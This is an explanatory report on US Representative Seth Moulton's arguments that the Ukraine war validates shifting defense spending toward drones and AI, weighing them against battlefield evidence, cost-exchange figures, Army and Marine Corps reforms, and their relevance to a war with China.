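# Seth Moulton on the lessons of drone and AI warfare in Ukraine

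## Who is Seth Moulton, and what are his views on the war based on?

Seth Moulton is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from Massachusetts and a former Marine infantry officer. Since Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he has argued that the war proves the US military spends too much on expensive older weapons and adopts drones and artificial intelligence too slowly. He also wants international rules for AI in weapons. He held these positions before the invasion and set out most of them in a 2019 speech and, with seven colleagues, in a 2020 congressional report, when his main long-term worry was China.

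### Career and powers

Moulton earned a physics degree from Harvard in 2001, then became a Marine officer and rose to captain. He served four tours in Iraq and, according to 12 News' *Rep. Seth Wilbur Moulton*, was among the first American servicemembers to enter Baghdad in 2003, in a war he opposed. He later earned master's degrees in business and public policy. He entered the House on January 3, 2015, according to We Vote Project's *Seth Moulton*. His infantry tours gave him first-hand knowledge of ground combat, but they came long before small attack drones were common in battle, so his views on drones are not based on his own combat experience.

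In August 2026, Seth Moulton's congressional office listed him as a member of three committees: Armed Services, Transportation and Infrastructure, and the Select Committee on Strategic Competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He is also the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the Armed Services subcommittee on Strategic Forces, which handles nuclear weapons, missile defense and military space programs. Other subcommittees mostly handle small Army drones. The China committee investigates and holds hearings but does not write laws. Through it, he works on issues involving China, which the Pentagon calls its pacing threat, the rival against which it measures its forces.

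Members of the Armed Services Committee can question military leaders in public. At a hearing on June 4, 2025, for example, Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll told the committee that Ukraine had just hit Russia's bomber force with about 100 cheap drones. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Driscoll said the attack cost tens of thousands of dollars and called it a "stark illustration of modern warfare."

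Members can also amend the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy and authorizes military spending. The committee debates amendments at a yearly session called the markup. At the 2025 markup, Moulton proposed barring Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth from halting aid to Ukraine without President Trump's direct authorization. The proposal followed a reported pause in aid that Hegseth and his policy chief, Elbridge Colby, had ordered without the White House's knowledge, according to Jewish Insider's *House Armed Services Committee Democrats criticize Pentagon for rogue moves on Ukraine* (2025).

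As a member of the House, Moulton has no vote on treaties, which the president negotiates and the Senate must approve by a two-thirds vote. A representative who wants a treaty on military AI can press officials, write articles and try to put language into bills.

### Drones, autonomy and targeting software

Much of the argument about Ukraine concerns how much of an attack a person still controls. An attack on a supply truck on a road behind the front can serve as an example.

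The simplest way to hit the truck is with a one-way attack drone, a cheap uncrewed aircraft that destroys itself on its target. A pilot watches live video from the drone's camera, finds the truck and steers the drone into it. The weak point is the radio link. Jamming drowns out the radio or satellite signals that a drone needs for control and navigation, and can leave the pilot with a blank screen in the last seconds.

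Guidance over the last stretch of the flight lets a drone hit its target even if the signal drops. The pilot still finds and chooses the specific truck to hit, then marks it on the screen. Software on the drone tracks that truck in the camera picture and steers the drone into it.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Here the crew would send the drone toward a stretch of road with instructions to look for military vehicles. The software would classify the truck as a military vehicle and attack it without anyone having chosen that truck. Autonomous weapons don't have to fly. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, published a timeline with its 2023 interview of Moulton that includes South Korea's 2006 plans for border sentry robots that could track and target fully autonomously.

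AI-enabled targeting is software that finds, identifies or ranks targets, whether a person or a machine then decides to fire. In "Mosaic Warfare," a concept from the Pentagon research agency DARPA, cheap uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles would find targets and pass them to a human decision-maker, who could immediately order another weapon in the network to strike. An army can therefore use a great deal of AI without fielding any autonomous weapons, and a drone that a person steers by video needs no AI on board to kill a tank crew. Evidence that steered drones destroy tanks is not evidence about autonomous weapons, though the phrase "drone and AI warfare" makes the two easy to confuse.

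### The Future of Defense Task Force

The fullest statement of Moulton's program is the report of the Future of Defense Task Force, which he chaired with the Indiana Republican Jim Banks. The House Armed Services Committee gave the panel of four Democrats and four Republicans the job of reviewing US forces against future threats, and the panel released its report on September 29, 2020, according to Brookings' *The Future of Defense Task Force's final report* (2020). The Future of Defense Task Force (2020) named China as the most significant threat over the next 20 to 30 years and Russia as the most immediate one. Its survey of threats mentioned Ukraine as a victim of Russian intervention, not as a source of lessons about weapons.

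The members objected to the money spent on legacy systems, older types of weapon that still take up budget and personnel. They warned that on the current course these systems would still make up 70 percent of the military's equipment in 2030, a figure they took from the former Pentagon policy chief Michèle Flournoy and her co-author Gabrielle Chefitz. They argued that China could develop anti-ship weapons for a fraction of the cost of American aircraft carriers, so it was not trying to match them ship for ship. Flournoy asked the members whether the money for one carrier might do more good if it went to uncrewed surveillance aircraft, refueling, electronic warfare and long-range strike weapons.

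The formal recommendation was more cautious than that. The members did not name any tank, ship or aircraft to retire. They asked Congress to commission studies of which weapons could survive the threats of the next 50 years. The studies would come from the RAND Corporation or a similar research institute, and from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. A panel from Congress, the Pentagon and industry would then recommend what to retire, replace or refurbish. A step like this was necessary because counting old systems does not show which of them would fail in a war.

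The members took the Manhattan Project, the crash program that built the atomic bomb, as their model for AI. They wanted the United States to "win the artificial intelligence race," and they blamed "cultural resistance" in the Pentagon for slow adoption. Their most concrete proposal would require each Major Defense Acquisition Program, the Pentagon's category for its costliest purchases, to evaluate at least one AI or autonomous alternative before it received funding. The Army could still buy a crewed helicopter, for example, but only after comparing it with an uncrewed or AI-driven option.

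Directly after calling to win the race, the members called for a global AI treaty modeled on the Geneva Conventions and the treaties on chemical weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons. It would cover both civilian and military uses. Democracies would lead the drafting and aim to have every nation sign, and the parties could amend the text as the technology changed.

The members noted that about 25 countries had called for a ban on autonomous weapons, but did not ask for one themselves. The United States opposed a ban, arguing that such weapons would aim more accurately and spare civilians. The members thought the weapons might distinguish combatants from civilians more reliably, or that armies might use them indiscriminately on a new scale. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the members remarked that "appropriate" could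 be interpreted broadly.

Moulton and Banks, the chairs of the Future of Defense Task Force, published a progress report on March 15, 2022, less than three weeks after the invasion. Of 55 specific proposals, the Future of Defense Task Force (2022) rated 14 as fully or nearly carried out, 34 as partly carried out or begun, and seven as stalled or facing serious barriers. The ratings measured laws and orders rather than whether troops had received equipment. A new law required the Pentagon to review its major systems and brief Congress, but the chairs wrote that the fight to retire older weapons was "just beginning." The report's summary and main findings do not mention Ukraine.

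### What Moulton thought before the invasion

Eight members signed the 2020 report, so it is an uncertain guide to Moulton's own views. His speech on February 12, 2019, at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, is a better guide. According to the summary in Brookings' *Rep. Seth Moulton on geopolitical threats, defense spending, lessons learned, and more*, he objected that the country spent 16 times as much on aircraft carriers as on cyber defense, although China attacked the United States through the internet every day and had never attacked a carrier. This argument is weak as it stands, since carriers may have gone unattacked because they deter attacks. He also said that tighter budgets had forced Russia and China to develop smaller, cheaper, newer weapons. He wanted the United States to "dramatically up our investment in autonomous, hypersonic, and cyber weapons."

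In the same speech, Moulton also said that arms control had to extend to AI because authoritarian governments have an inherent advantage in developing AI weapons, and that Americans should consider which limits on autonomous weapons would make them safer. He presented arms control as a source of strategic advantage as well as restraint.

Three years before the invasion, Moulton already thought that the United States overpaid for old weapons, should build more autonomous ones and should seek limits on them. In May 2023 he told The Cipher Brief that Ukraine had "completely validated" the task force's conclusion. He may be right, but he had settled on that conclusion in 2019 and was likely to notice evidence that fit it. The task force also did not foresee the war's weapons in any detail. Its list of nine dangerous emerging technologies, which includes AI and quantum computing, has no entry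 for cheap attack drones, although its members wrote elsewhere about swarms and about rivals who would build "nimble and inexpensive sling shots."

### Two visits to Ukraine

Moulton first traveled to Ukraine while Russian troops were massing near the border. The Hill's *Gallego leads congressional delegation to Ukraine* (2021) dates the trip to the weekend of December 11–12, 2021. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, led the group, and all five members belonged to the Armed Services Committee.

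Moulton returned to Ukraine a year later. An undated report by WHDH, a Boston television station, describes his tour of Kyiv with representatives from Arizona, California and South Carolina as his second visit to the country and his first since the war began. (The station wrongly called him a former Navy SEAL.) Those states match the delegation listed in *Sara Jacobs in Kiyv* (Jennewein, 2022): Gallego, Sara Jacobs and Salud Carbajal of California, Joe Wilson of South Carolina, and Moulton. Jennewein's article of December 13 describes a weekend visit, which puts the trip on December 10–11, 2022. The visit covered military intelligence, special operations and American support.

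Moulton told WHDH that he saw a functioning city with visible scars, and that the group ate dinner about 50 yards from the site of a missile strike. On December 14, he said that Ukraine was doing "incredibly well" but needed American aid faster, and that it had to retake more territory before Russia would negotiate, according to GBH's *Putin is not going to stop* (2022). Gallego likewise brought home a request for more weapons, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *Bipartisan Congressional Delegation Visits Ukraine, Says More Support Needed* (2022).

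Moulton saw wartime Kyiv for himself on these trips. But none of these accounts links any remark of his on drones or AI to either visit, so they do not show that his views on military technology came from what he saw there.

### Main statements, 2022 to 2026

- March 15, 2022: Moulton and Banks report that the effort to retire older weapons has barely started.
- November 22, 2022: Moulton discusses how the Pentagon could use commercial technology to regain its military edge, at an online event, Hudson Institute's *Exploiting Commercial Innovation to Regain Military Advantage* (2022).
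- December 14, 2022: back from Kyiv, he calls for faster aid.
- March 2023: he takes part in a second think-tank event, on support for Ukraine's defense, hosted by the Hudson Institute (2023).
- May 30, 2023: he tells The Cipher Brief that Ukraine has confirmed the task force's conclusion, and argues for international limits on military AI.
- July 2025: he offers his amendment on aid to Ukraine.
- June 4, 2026: he votes in committee against the defense authorization act. He objects to an "already-bloated defense budget" in Office of Congressman Seth Moulton's *Moulton Votes No on NDAA Passage in House Armed Services Committee* (2026).
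- September 17, 2026: he explains his vote for sanctions on Russia, saying in a statement from the Office of Congressman Seth Moulton (2026) that Ukraine "deserves every chance that we can give them to win this war."

Moulton has supported Ukraine throughout this period, but his view of the budget has shifted in emphasis. In 2019 he told an audience at Brookings that the budget's size mattered less than whether the money met future challenges. By 2026 its size had become a reason for him to vote no.

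### Position after the 2026 primary

Moulton ran for the US Senate in 2026 and lost the Democratic primary on September 1 to the incumbent, Ed Markey. With about 96 percent of ballots counted, Markey led 64.9 percent to 35.1 percent (Lee, *80-Year-Old Sen. Ed Markey Holds Off Younger Challenger in Democratic Primary*, 2026). Many observers saw the race as a generational contest between Markey, 80, and Moulton, 47. Markey won reelection in November (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Markey reelected, vows 'epic fight' for his progressive agenda*, 2026).

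Dan Koh won the Democratic nomination for Moulton's House seat, also on September 1, with 43 percent of the vote, and was the heavy favorite against the Republican Micah Jones, according to Smith (2026), in *Koh comes out on top in crowded primary race to replace Moulton*. Under the Twentieth Amendment, Moulton's term ends at noon on January 3, 2027. Until then he can still vote on any defense bill that reaches the House floor. The Senate seat would have given him a vote on treaties.

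## What does Moulton say the war shows, and does the evidence support him?

In May 2023 The Cipher Brief asked Moulton whether the war had changed the case that the Future of Defense Task Force made in 2020. He answered that Ukraine had "completely validated" it, and gave two reasons. The first was that Ukraine was winning "against all odds" because it embraced new technology while Russia was "still fighting like it's 1985." The second was that where the two armies still fought from trenches with artillery, the losses showed what kind of war the United States should avoid.

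Together these reasons leave little room for the war to count against him, since both success with new technology and bloodshed with old methods would confirm the task force's conclusion. But broadly, both armies adopted the new technology and went on fighting a slow, bloody war from trenches, which is harder to reconcile with that conclusion.

### Russia's adaptation and Ukraine's recovery

Ukraine's counteroffensive in the summer of 2023 failed to break through the Russian lines. Russia then took 3,604 square kilometers of Ukraine in 2024 and 4,831 in 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 31, 2025* (2025). The 2025 gains were only 0.8 percent of the country, and Ukraine's General Staff put Russian casualties that year at 416,570. But Russia's advance had sped up, and drones were a large part of the reason. Russian drone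 crews attacked the roads that supplied Ukrainian positions, and small groups of infantry slipped between those positions. Rubikon, an elite Russian drone organization, spread its operators along the front in April and May 2025. Russian factories also made more drones steered through a fiber-optic cable, which jamming hardly affects. The range of these drones grew from about 7 kilometers in early spring to about 20 that summer, and later versions reach 50 to 60.

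The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) study of drones in the war describes how, earlier in the same contest, Ukraine consistently out-innovated Russia with commercial technology and Russian forces quickly copied what worked. By mid-2025 each side was making small drones in the low millions a year, according to European Security & Defence's *Beyond the drone line* (2025). In May 2026 Russia launched more than 8,000 Shahed-type drones and decoys at Ukrainian cities, about twice as many as a year before, according to Kasapoğlu's Hudson Institute report, *Ukraine's Drone War*. Moulton's remark about 1985 may have been partly true in 2023, but it was wrong by 2025.

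The war turned again in 2026, this time in a way that supports Moulton's view. Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February, and *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, by three former Pentagon officials (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn), credits this largely to bigger drone operations. Ukrainian drones were also hitting targets 30 to 100 kilometers behind the front, including the radar and jamming sites that protected Russian troops. *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (Tucker, 2026) describes Ukrainian forces using robots to retake territory while risking fewer people.

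"Won" is too strong. *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that Russia took about 140 square kilometers in October 2026 and lost 167, and that the Institute for the Study of War judged it had lost the initiative across the theater. At that net gain of 27 square kilometers a month, Ukraine would need almost 15 years to recover what Russia took in 2025 alone. By Jomini of the West's count in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (2026), Ukraine gained no ground in the last week of November. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026* (Bern, 2026) reported that Russia was intensifying its strikes on Kyiv and other cities.

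A deeper problem with Moulton's second reason is that new technology did not get the armies out of the trenches and may have helped keep them there. Drones watch and attack within about six miles of the front on either side, by Kasapoğlu's account, so a force that gathers for a breakthrough risks destruction before it reaches the fight. Ukrainian soldiers hold the line in teams of two or three, often 50 meters apart. The Institute for the Study of War observed that even Russia's faster advances of 2025 went at walking pace. The weapons Moulton wants the United States to buy therefore partly cause the attrition he wants it to avoid. He could fairly reply that an army without drones would do even worse in such a war.

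The fighting in the Black Sea supports the task force better, though Moulton did not bring it up in the interview. Ukraine had almost no navy left by March 2022. It built small uncrewed boats with a camera, a satellite link and an explosive charge in the bow, and Kasapoğlu estimates that Ukrainian forces have since destroyed or damaged roughly 30 percent of the naval force centered on Russia's Black Sea Fleet. This resembles what the task force feared for American carriers. But short distances helped Ukraine, since a boat can travel from Odesa to Sevastopol in under 12 hours at 15 knots. The Taiwan Strait is narrow enough for similar attacks, but distances across most of the western Pacific are too long.

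### The $10 million tank and the $3,000 drone

At a House hearing in June 2025, Moulton spoke of "$10 million tanks killed by $3000 drones," according to the transcript from DVIDS, the US military's media service. CSIS's *Lessons from the Ukraine Conflict* cites a NATO figure that Ukrainian drones account for more than 65 percent of destroyed Russian tanks. That share is partly due to Ukraine's shortage of artillery, which made it rely more on drones.

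His price comparison doesn't account for drones that fail to destroy their targets. One $10 million tank costs as much as about 3,300 drones, but the exchange ratio is that high only if every drone destroys a tank. If each launched drone has a chance *p* of destroying one, an army needs on average 1/*p* drones per tank, and the ratio falls to about 3,300*p* to 1.

| Drones per destroyed tank | Cost of the drones | Ratio of tank price to drone cost |
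|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,000 | about 3,300 to 1 |
| 10 | $30,000 | about 330 to 1 |
| 50 | $150,000 | about 67 to 1 |
| 100 | $300,000 | about 33 to 1 |

The most useful figures on real performance come from Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London. Their paper *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* reported that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small video-steered attack drones failed to reach their targets, and that most of those that did hit an armored vehicle failed to destroy it. If 20 to 40 of every 100 drones arrive and fewer than half of those destroy a vehicle, an army would need more than five drones per vehicle in good conditions and more than ten in bad ones. If only one hit in ten destroys the vehicle, it would need 25 to 50.

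Even at 50 drones per tank, the exchange strongly favors the drone, so Moulton's point holds, though the advantage is about a fiftieth of what his figures suggest. Online video encourages the larger estimate because attack drones film their own successes and both armies have strong reasons to publish them. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who spent six months in a Ukrainian drone team, wrote that standard models were "highly susceptible" to jamming and that he ended his tour "a bit disillusioned," according to Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026).

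The $3,000 price may not hold for the United States either. Kasapoğlu notes that drones with American or European parts cost much more than those with Chinese ones, and a military preparing for war with China can hardly rely on Chinese suppliers. The American-supplied Hornet costs just under $10,000 to produce, according to Horowitz and colleagues. At that price, every ratio in the table would fall by about two-thirds.

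The ratio also leaves out the people and equipment behind each drone. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces number about 20,000, and every maneuver brigade also has at least one drone company or battalion. These units need training, spare parts, batteries and transport under fire. Both armies trace control signals back to the pilots, who CSIS says are often easier to find than their aircraft. Defenders put nets over roads and cages on vehicles, and jam the radio links. Rain, fog and snow also hamper drones, and Russian troops timed many of their 2025 attacks for bad weather.

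A more basic objection is that comparing the price of a weapon with the price of its target ignores that the two do different jobs. A bullet costs far less than training a soldier, but armies still keep infantry. A small one-way attack drone can stop a tank, but it cannot carry a crew and a large gun across ground under fire or support soldiers as they take and hold a position. General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, made a version of this argument when he told Moulton that the Army would still need mobile armored protection. Robots have begun to take over some of these tasks. In April 2026, Ukrainian units reportedly captured a Russian position using only aerial and ground drones.

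Moulton's case would be stronger if he could show that tanks no longer get close enough to do their job. A NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025 offers some evidence of that. About ten Ukrainians notionally destroyed 17 armored vehicles in half a day, according to accounts that Kasapoğlu cites. But the attacking force had moved as if drones could not see it, so the result may reflect poor preparation more than the limits of armor.

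### How jamming leads to autonomy

Jamming gives both armies a practical reason to put more software on their drones. The pressure builds in steps:

1. As the drone nears a target with a jammer beside it, the pilot's signal weakens and the jamming gets stronger, until the radio link fails.
2. The crew can switch frequencies, relay the signal through another drone or use a fiber-optic cable. Radio fixes last until the enemy adapts, and a cable limits how far and how freely the drone can fly.
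3. If the link fails after the pilot has chosen a target, tracking software on the drone must finish the attack.
4. If satellite navigation fails as well, the drone must find its way by other means, such as matching the ground below to stored images.
5. If the link fails before anyone has chosen a target, the drone must find one itself or go to waste. A drone that does so is an autonomous weapon.

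An army can stop short of the last step and accept the lost drones, but it will lose more of them the farther out the enemy can jam.

By late 2026, target-following software was in regular use. At a Ukrainian test site, reporters for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) watched a pilot select a moving car with a drone called the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, then let go of the controls as the drone flew itself to the car. The system takes over for the last 500 meters, and dozens of Ukrainian units use it. The test drone carried no explosive and faced no enemy, but Horowitz and colleagues also report that the model keeps working when Russian jamming cuts the link.

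Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company that makes the drone, told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective," but he gave no test results to support the figure. His staff said that humans always select the target. Azhnyuk said, though, that the technology can let a drone choose a target autonomously, which suggests that the human role depends more on what the maker and the army decide than on technical limits.

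The clearest apparent case of a drone that picks its own targets is Russia's V2U, a strike drone with a Chinese minicomputer and an Nvidia processor. Ukraine's military intelligence agency published its technical details in 2025. Its components show that it has the computing power to pick targets, but not how often it has done so in combat or how well. Kasapoğlu treats it as an exception and finds that a person still flies or supervises most drones. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a September report by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, likewise said that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

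### Delta and AI-enabled targeting

Most of the war's AI helps people find and share targets. Much of that work runs through Delta, Ukraine's cloud-based system for managing the battlefield. A reconnaissance drone might film a truck behind Russian lines and stream the video into Delta, where software analyzes it. Other units can see the result, check that the truck is not Ukrainian and agree on who will attack it. People still decide whether to fire, but the crew that attacks does not need to have found the truck itself, which shortens the time between sighting and strike. Delta also helps keep drones in the same airspace out of each other's way.

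Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll told senators in May 2026 that Delta connects every Ukrainian drone, sensor and weapon in a single network and that the US Army's own systems do not do this, according to Rev's transcript, *Army Budget Hearing*. "Every" is probably an exaggeration, since Ukraine's army flies hundreds of types of drone. Driscoll was also asking Congress for more freedom over his budget, though he was admitting a weakness in his own service.

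Moulton did not mention jamming or Delta in the 2023 interview or in his questions at the 2025 hearing. He spoke about Ukraine's "innovations" in general and about the price of drones, and his remarks on AI concerned weapons in general. He thus left out the most concrete military argument for AI from the war. That argument is uncomfortable for him because the jamming that makes AI useful also gives an army a reason to remove the human control he wants to protect.

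### Have drones changed war or only tactics?

Justin Bronk, a senior research fellow at RUSI, thinks many Western politicians and officers have drawn the wrong conclusion from Ukraine. He told Forces News that drones "are not a replacement for your high-end weapon systems" and that armies increasingly need drones to get those systems to their targets. Conditions in Ukraine support his caution, because Ukraine uses drones to make up for shortages of artillery, armor, aircraft and soldiers, and neither side controls the air. A military with strong air power might fight a very different war.

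An essay in War on the Rocks compares drones in Ukraine to medieval cavalry. It cites the historian Jeremy Black, who argued that cavalry dominated medieval battlefields because states had lost the ability to raise disciplined infantry, not because horsemen were inherently superior. Drones may likewise dominate in Ukraine because other forces there are weak. The essay accepts that the innovation is real but doubts that it amounts to a revolution, a position that revises some of its authors' earlier views.

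The Carnegie Endowment (2026) disagrees, arguing that the changes in Ukraine, taken together, are a "revolution in military affairs," a structural shift in warfare. It points out that Iranian drones have also caused trouble for American and Gulf forces, which have plenty of expensive weapons. This is the best answer to the claim that drones matter only when poorly equipped armies fight each other. Prices help explain the trouble, since a Shahed costs $20,000 to $30,000 and the most advanced Patriot interceptor costs about $3.7 million, more than 120 times as much.

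The war still does not show that drones can replace older weapons. In RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, an analyst credits Ukraine's recovery in 2026 partly to better use of drones, but much more to combining them with infantry, artillery and other tools. That supports Moulton's demand for more drones but weakens the case for paying for them by giving up the forces that fight alongside them.

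## What does he want the US military to change, and has it done so?

Moulton wants the armed forces to retire older weapons and spend the money on drones, missiles and software, as the Marine Corps began to do in 2020. The Army has made some of these changes since 2025. But it is still developing a new tank, and the two leaders most closely tied to its reforms left in 2026.

### The hearing of June 4, 2025

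Moulton made his case to Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll and General Randy George at a House Armed Services Committee hearing. About a month earlier, they had announced the Army Transformation Initiative, a plan to cancel weapons programs, shrink headquarters and put more drones in combat units. The committee's Republican chairman, Mike Rogers, supported the goal but told them "we need to see your homework." He also told the Army to follow the example of Force Design 2030, and Moulton agreed. Under that plan, the Marine Corps gave up tanks and much of its conventional artillery for missiles, drones and dispersed units.

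According to DVIDS's official captions, Moulton began by describing a conversation with George the year before, in a room secured for classified discussions. Moulton had pointed out that the Marines were relying less on tanks and replacing traditional artillery with rockets and missiles. By Moulton's account, George had replied that the Army needed everything it had. Moulton now asked what had changed in 12 months.

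George remembered that conversation as "very specific to tanks," and he still thought the Army needed them. The Marines could no longer provide tanks, he said, so the Army might have to. He wanted them to be "software defined," which broadly means new software can give them new abilities. When Moulton asked whether he still wanted exactly the same number, George said the Army was converting three armored brigades in the National Guard to lighter, more mobile units. It had also put drones in its units and invested in autonomous machines to clear paths through enemy obstacles.

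Moulton then asked what tanks would do in the Pacific. George answered that China's army has tanks and that the US Army has to be ready to go anywhere, though he accepted that China was the pacing threat. Moulton said the Army should therefore design its forces for China and "not continue to be calibrated to an old threat in Europe." He added that he would love to destroy Chinese tanks with $1,000 American drones. George did not say how American tanks would reach a war over Taiwan or what they would do there.

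Moulton's last question on the subject was why the Army was five years behind the Marines. When Driscoll began to describe a tour of technology companies, Moulton cut him off and asked again. Driscoll then said that bureaucracy "got in the way of doing the right thing" and that the Army was copying the Marines' best practices. Bureaucracy may explain why the Army buys drones slowly, but not the disagreement over tanks, because George had a military reason for keeping them.

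Moulton spent his remaining time on the Army's birthday parade in Washington, which would include 24 tanks and 48 other armored vehicles. He said it would cost $45 million and asked how it would help defend the country. Driscoll said it would help with recruiting.

### Force Design 2030 and its critics

General David Berger, then commandant of the Marine Corps, launched Force Design 2030 in 2020. He wanted small groups of Marines to spread out across islands in the western Pacific, find Chinese ships, attack them with missiles and move before China could strike back. Tanks would be of little use for this and hard to transport.

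Moulton admires both what Berger changed and how he did it. He told The Cipher Brief in 2023 that the Marines had acted without guidance from the defense secretary and that the other services were now "scrambling to catch up." But Berger wrote his plan with China in mind, two years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so Moulton's favorite example of reform was not based on lessons from that war.

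A group of retired Marine generals, including former commandant Charles Krulak, campaigned against the plan. They objected that the Corps was giving up tanks, artillery and aircraft years before the new weapons would be ready, which would leave it less able to respond to a crisis elsewhere. They also doubted that small units within range of Chinese missiles could stay hidden and supplied, or that Asian governments would let them in.

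Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral who had written war plans for the Pacific, called Berger's plan "fantastic" at a February 2023 hearing that Moulton attended (House Armed Services Committee, *The Future of War*, 2023). He said Berger had first wanted to cut the fleet of large amphibious ships, which carry Marines to a landing, from 31 to 21 and add lighter ones, but retired generals and shipbuilding interests forced him to back down. Montgomery thought the large ships were not a priority for a war with China, though they would be for one in Korea. That partly supports the critics, whose main complaint was that the Corps had prepared for one war at the expense of others.

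The Army cannot simply copy the Marines, who could give up their tanks because they knew the Army would keep its own. If the Army gave up its tanks too, the United States would have none. Moulton has not asked for that, but he also has not said how many tanks the Army should keep.

### An AI component in every new weapon

Moulton made his broadest procurement proposal in November 2022. DefenseScoop's *HASC lawmaker Seth Moulton urges faster adoption — and more restraint* reports that he said every new weapon should have an AI component or at least be able to take one. This goes further than the 2020 task force, which only wanted the Pentagon to consider an AI or autonomous alternative before funding a major program. But the wording is loose enough that George's software-defined tank would probably qualify, so the Army could follow the rule and still buy the weapon Moulton most often criticizes.

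He also wanted the Pentagon to develop many more pilotless aircraft than crewed ones, because "robots fly planes better in most cases." As evidence he cited AlphaDogfight, a 2020 contest in which an AI program beat a human fighter pilot in simulated combat, and the autopilots on commercial flights. The autopilot comparison is weak, since an airliner follows a planned route with pilots on board and nobody trying to jam it or shoot it down. The simulation was better evidence, and AI has since flown real fighters. The House Armed Services Committee's *Fielding Technology and Innovation* (2026) records Brandon Tseng, president of the drone maker Shield AI, telling Congress in September 2024 that the Air Force secretary had flown in an F-16 piloted by his company's software that May.

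In 2023 Moulton was privately urging service chiefs to "get ahead of the Pentagon" and compete to be the first to adopt AI effectively, rather than wait for it to coordinate them. He worried that a draft House bill meant to speed up and govern the Pentagon's use of AI would slow it down instead. He accepted that competition would mean some duplicated work and higher costs, but did not mention the risk that the services would buy systems that cannot exchange data with one another.

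### Who protects the old weapons?

At the February 2023 hearing, Moulton asked about arms control and a possible independent cyber service, not drones. He pressed the Pentagon harder on older weapons in spring 2024, when Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Charles Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, came to defend their budget. In the transcript in Forbes' *‘Why Would You Delay Modernization?’*, he asks why they would delay new weapons "rather than following the lead of the Marine Corps" and cutting old ones.

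Moulton complained that when he recently asked Army leaders to name one old system they were cutting, Army Secretary Christine Wormuth named a helicopter still in development. Her answer was better than he acknowledged. The Army had canceled that crewed scout helicopter partly because it expected drones to do much of the scouting, and Moulton had called for fewer crewed aircraft. Austin also cited the M777 howitzer, which the Army was phasing out and had sent to Ukraine. Ukraine was relying heavily on such guns at the time, so the war did not prove that they were obsolete.

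Moulton told Austin he was not saying tanks would never be useful again, but he questioned Poland's large tank purchases and wondered what country it planned to invade with "these largely offensive weapons." This was a poor argument, because a country that loses ground to an invader needs a way to retake it. General James McConville, George's predecessor, had drawn the opposite lesson from Ukraine in April 2023. He said Javelin missiles had worked well while Ukraine was on the defensive, but "if you want to win, you do it with armor," according to the House hearing record. Ukraine's counteroffensive failed that summer even with armor, but that does not show that an army can attack without it.

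Congress is also part of the problem. At McConville's hearing, Representative Donald Norcross said that the Army had slowed its upgrades of Abrams tanks and that Congress had added money to raise the rate to about 90 a year. In September 2024, Representative Matt Gaetz said that the Armed Services Committee had cut ten F-35 fighters from a request for 68, but that the Appropriations Committee had restored them and added ten more. Moulton acknowledged that tanks and F-35s have many supporters in Congress, but told Austin that the Pentagon had to propose the "tough cuts."

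His complaint about drones was better founded. He said officials in charge of Replicator, a Pentagon program to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones, had told him that the United States would not catch up with Ukraine at its present pace. That September, Mark Valentine of the drone maker Skydio gave Congress his estimate that Ukraine used up about 10,000 small drones a month, while the whole US military owned about 5,000 and was buying roughly 1,000 a year. At that rate, a year's purchases would last Ukraine about three days. Valentine had a commercial interest in drone sales, but the gap is so large that the conclusion would hold even if his figures were far off.

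At the 2023 hearing, Christian Brose of Anduril, another company that sells autonomous weapons, named some ships, infantry fighting vehicles and older fighters that the military could cut, but he opposed taking away troops' current weapons before they receive new ones. He said people hold on to old equipment because "the future never shows up." His advice is more cautious than Moulton's call to cut old systems to pay for new ones, and it addresses one of the retired Marines' objections.

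### Which lessons apply in the Pacific?

Moulton uses a land war in Europe to argue for forces designed to fight China, mostly at sea and in the air. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, while the longest-range fiber-optic drones in Ukraine reach 50 to 60 kilometers. Guam, the main American base in the area, is roughly 2,700 kilometers from Taiwan. A $1,000 drone could destroy a Chinese tank only if the tank had landed or come close to shore and someone on Taiwan, in most cases a Taiwanese soldier, already had the drone.

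Small drones could therefore help Taiwan defend its beaches and cities, provided they arrived before a war began. Montgomery warned that the United States could not resupply Taiwan as it had Ukraine, so he wanted to store munitions there in advance. Peter Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, recommended uncrewed systems, mobile air defenses and cheap "smart" sea mines. Mines fit Moulton's argument about cost, though he rarely mentions them. Larger one-way attack drones travel much farther than small ones, and the Army sent one such model, LUCAS, to the 2026 war with Iran.

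At longer ranges, American forces need large, expensive weapons. Montgomery called the long-range anti-ship missile the most critical weapon for a war with China. He estimated from his war games that the United States needed 1,000 to 1,200 of them and had 240. The Pentagon had been asking for only 38 to 50 a year, and at 50 a year, closing the gap would take at least 15 years.

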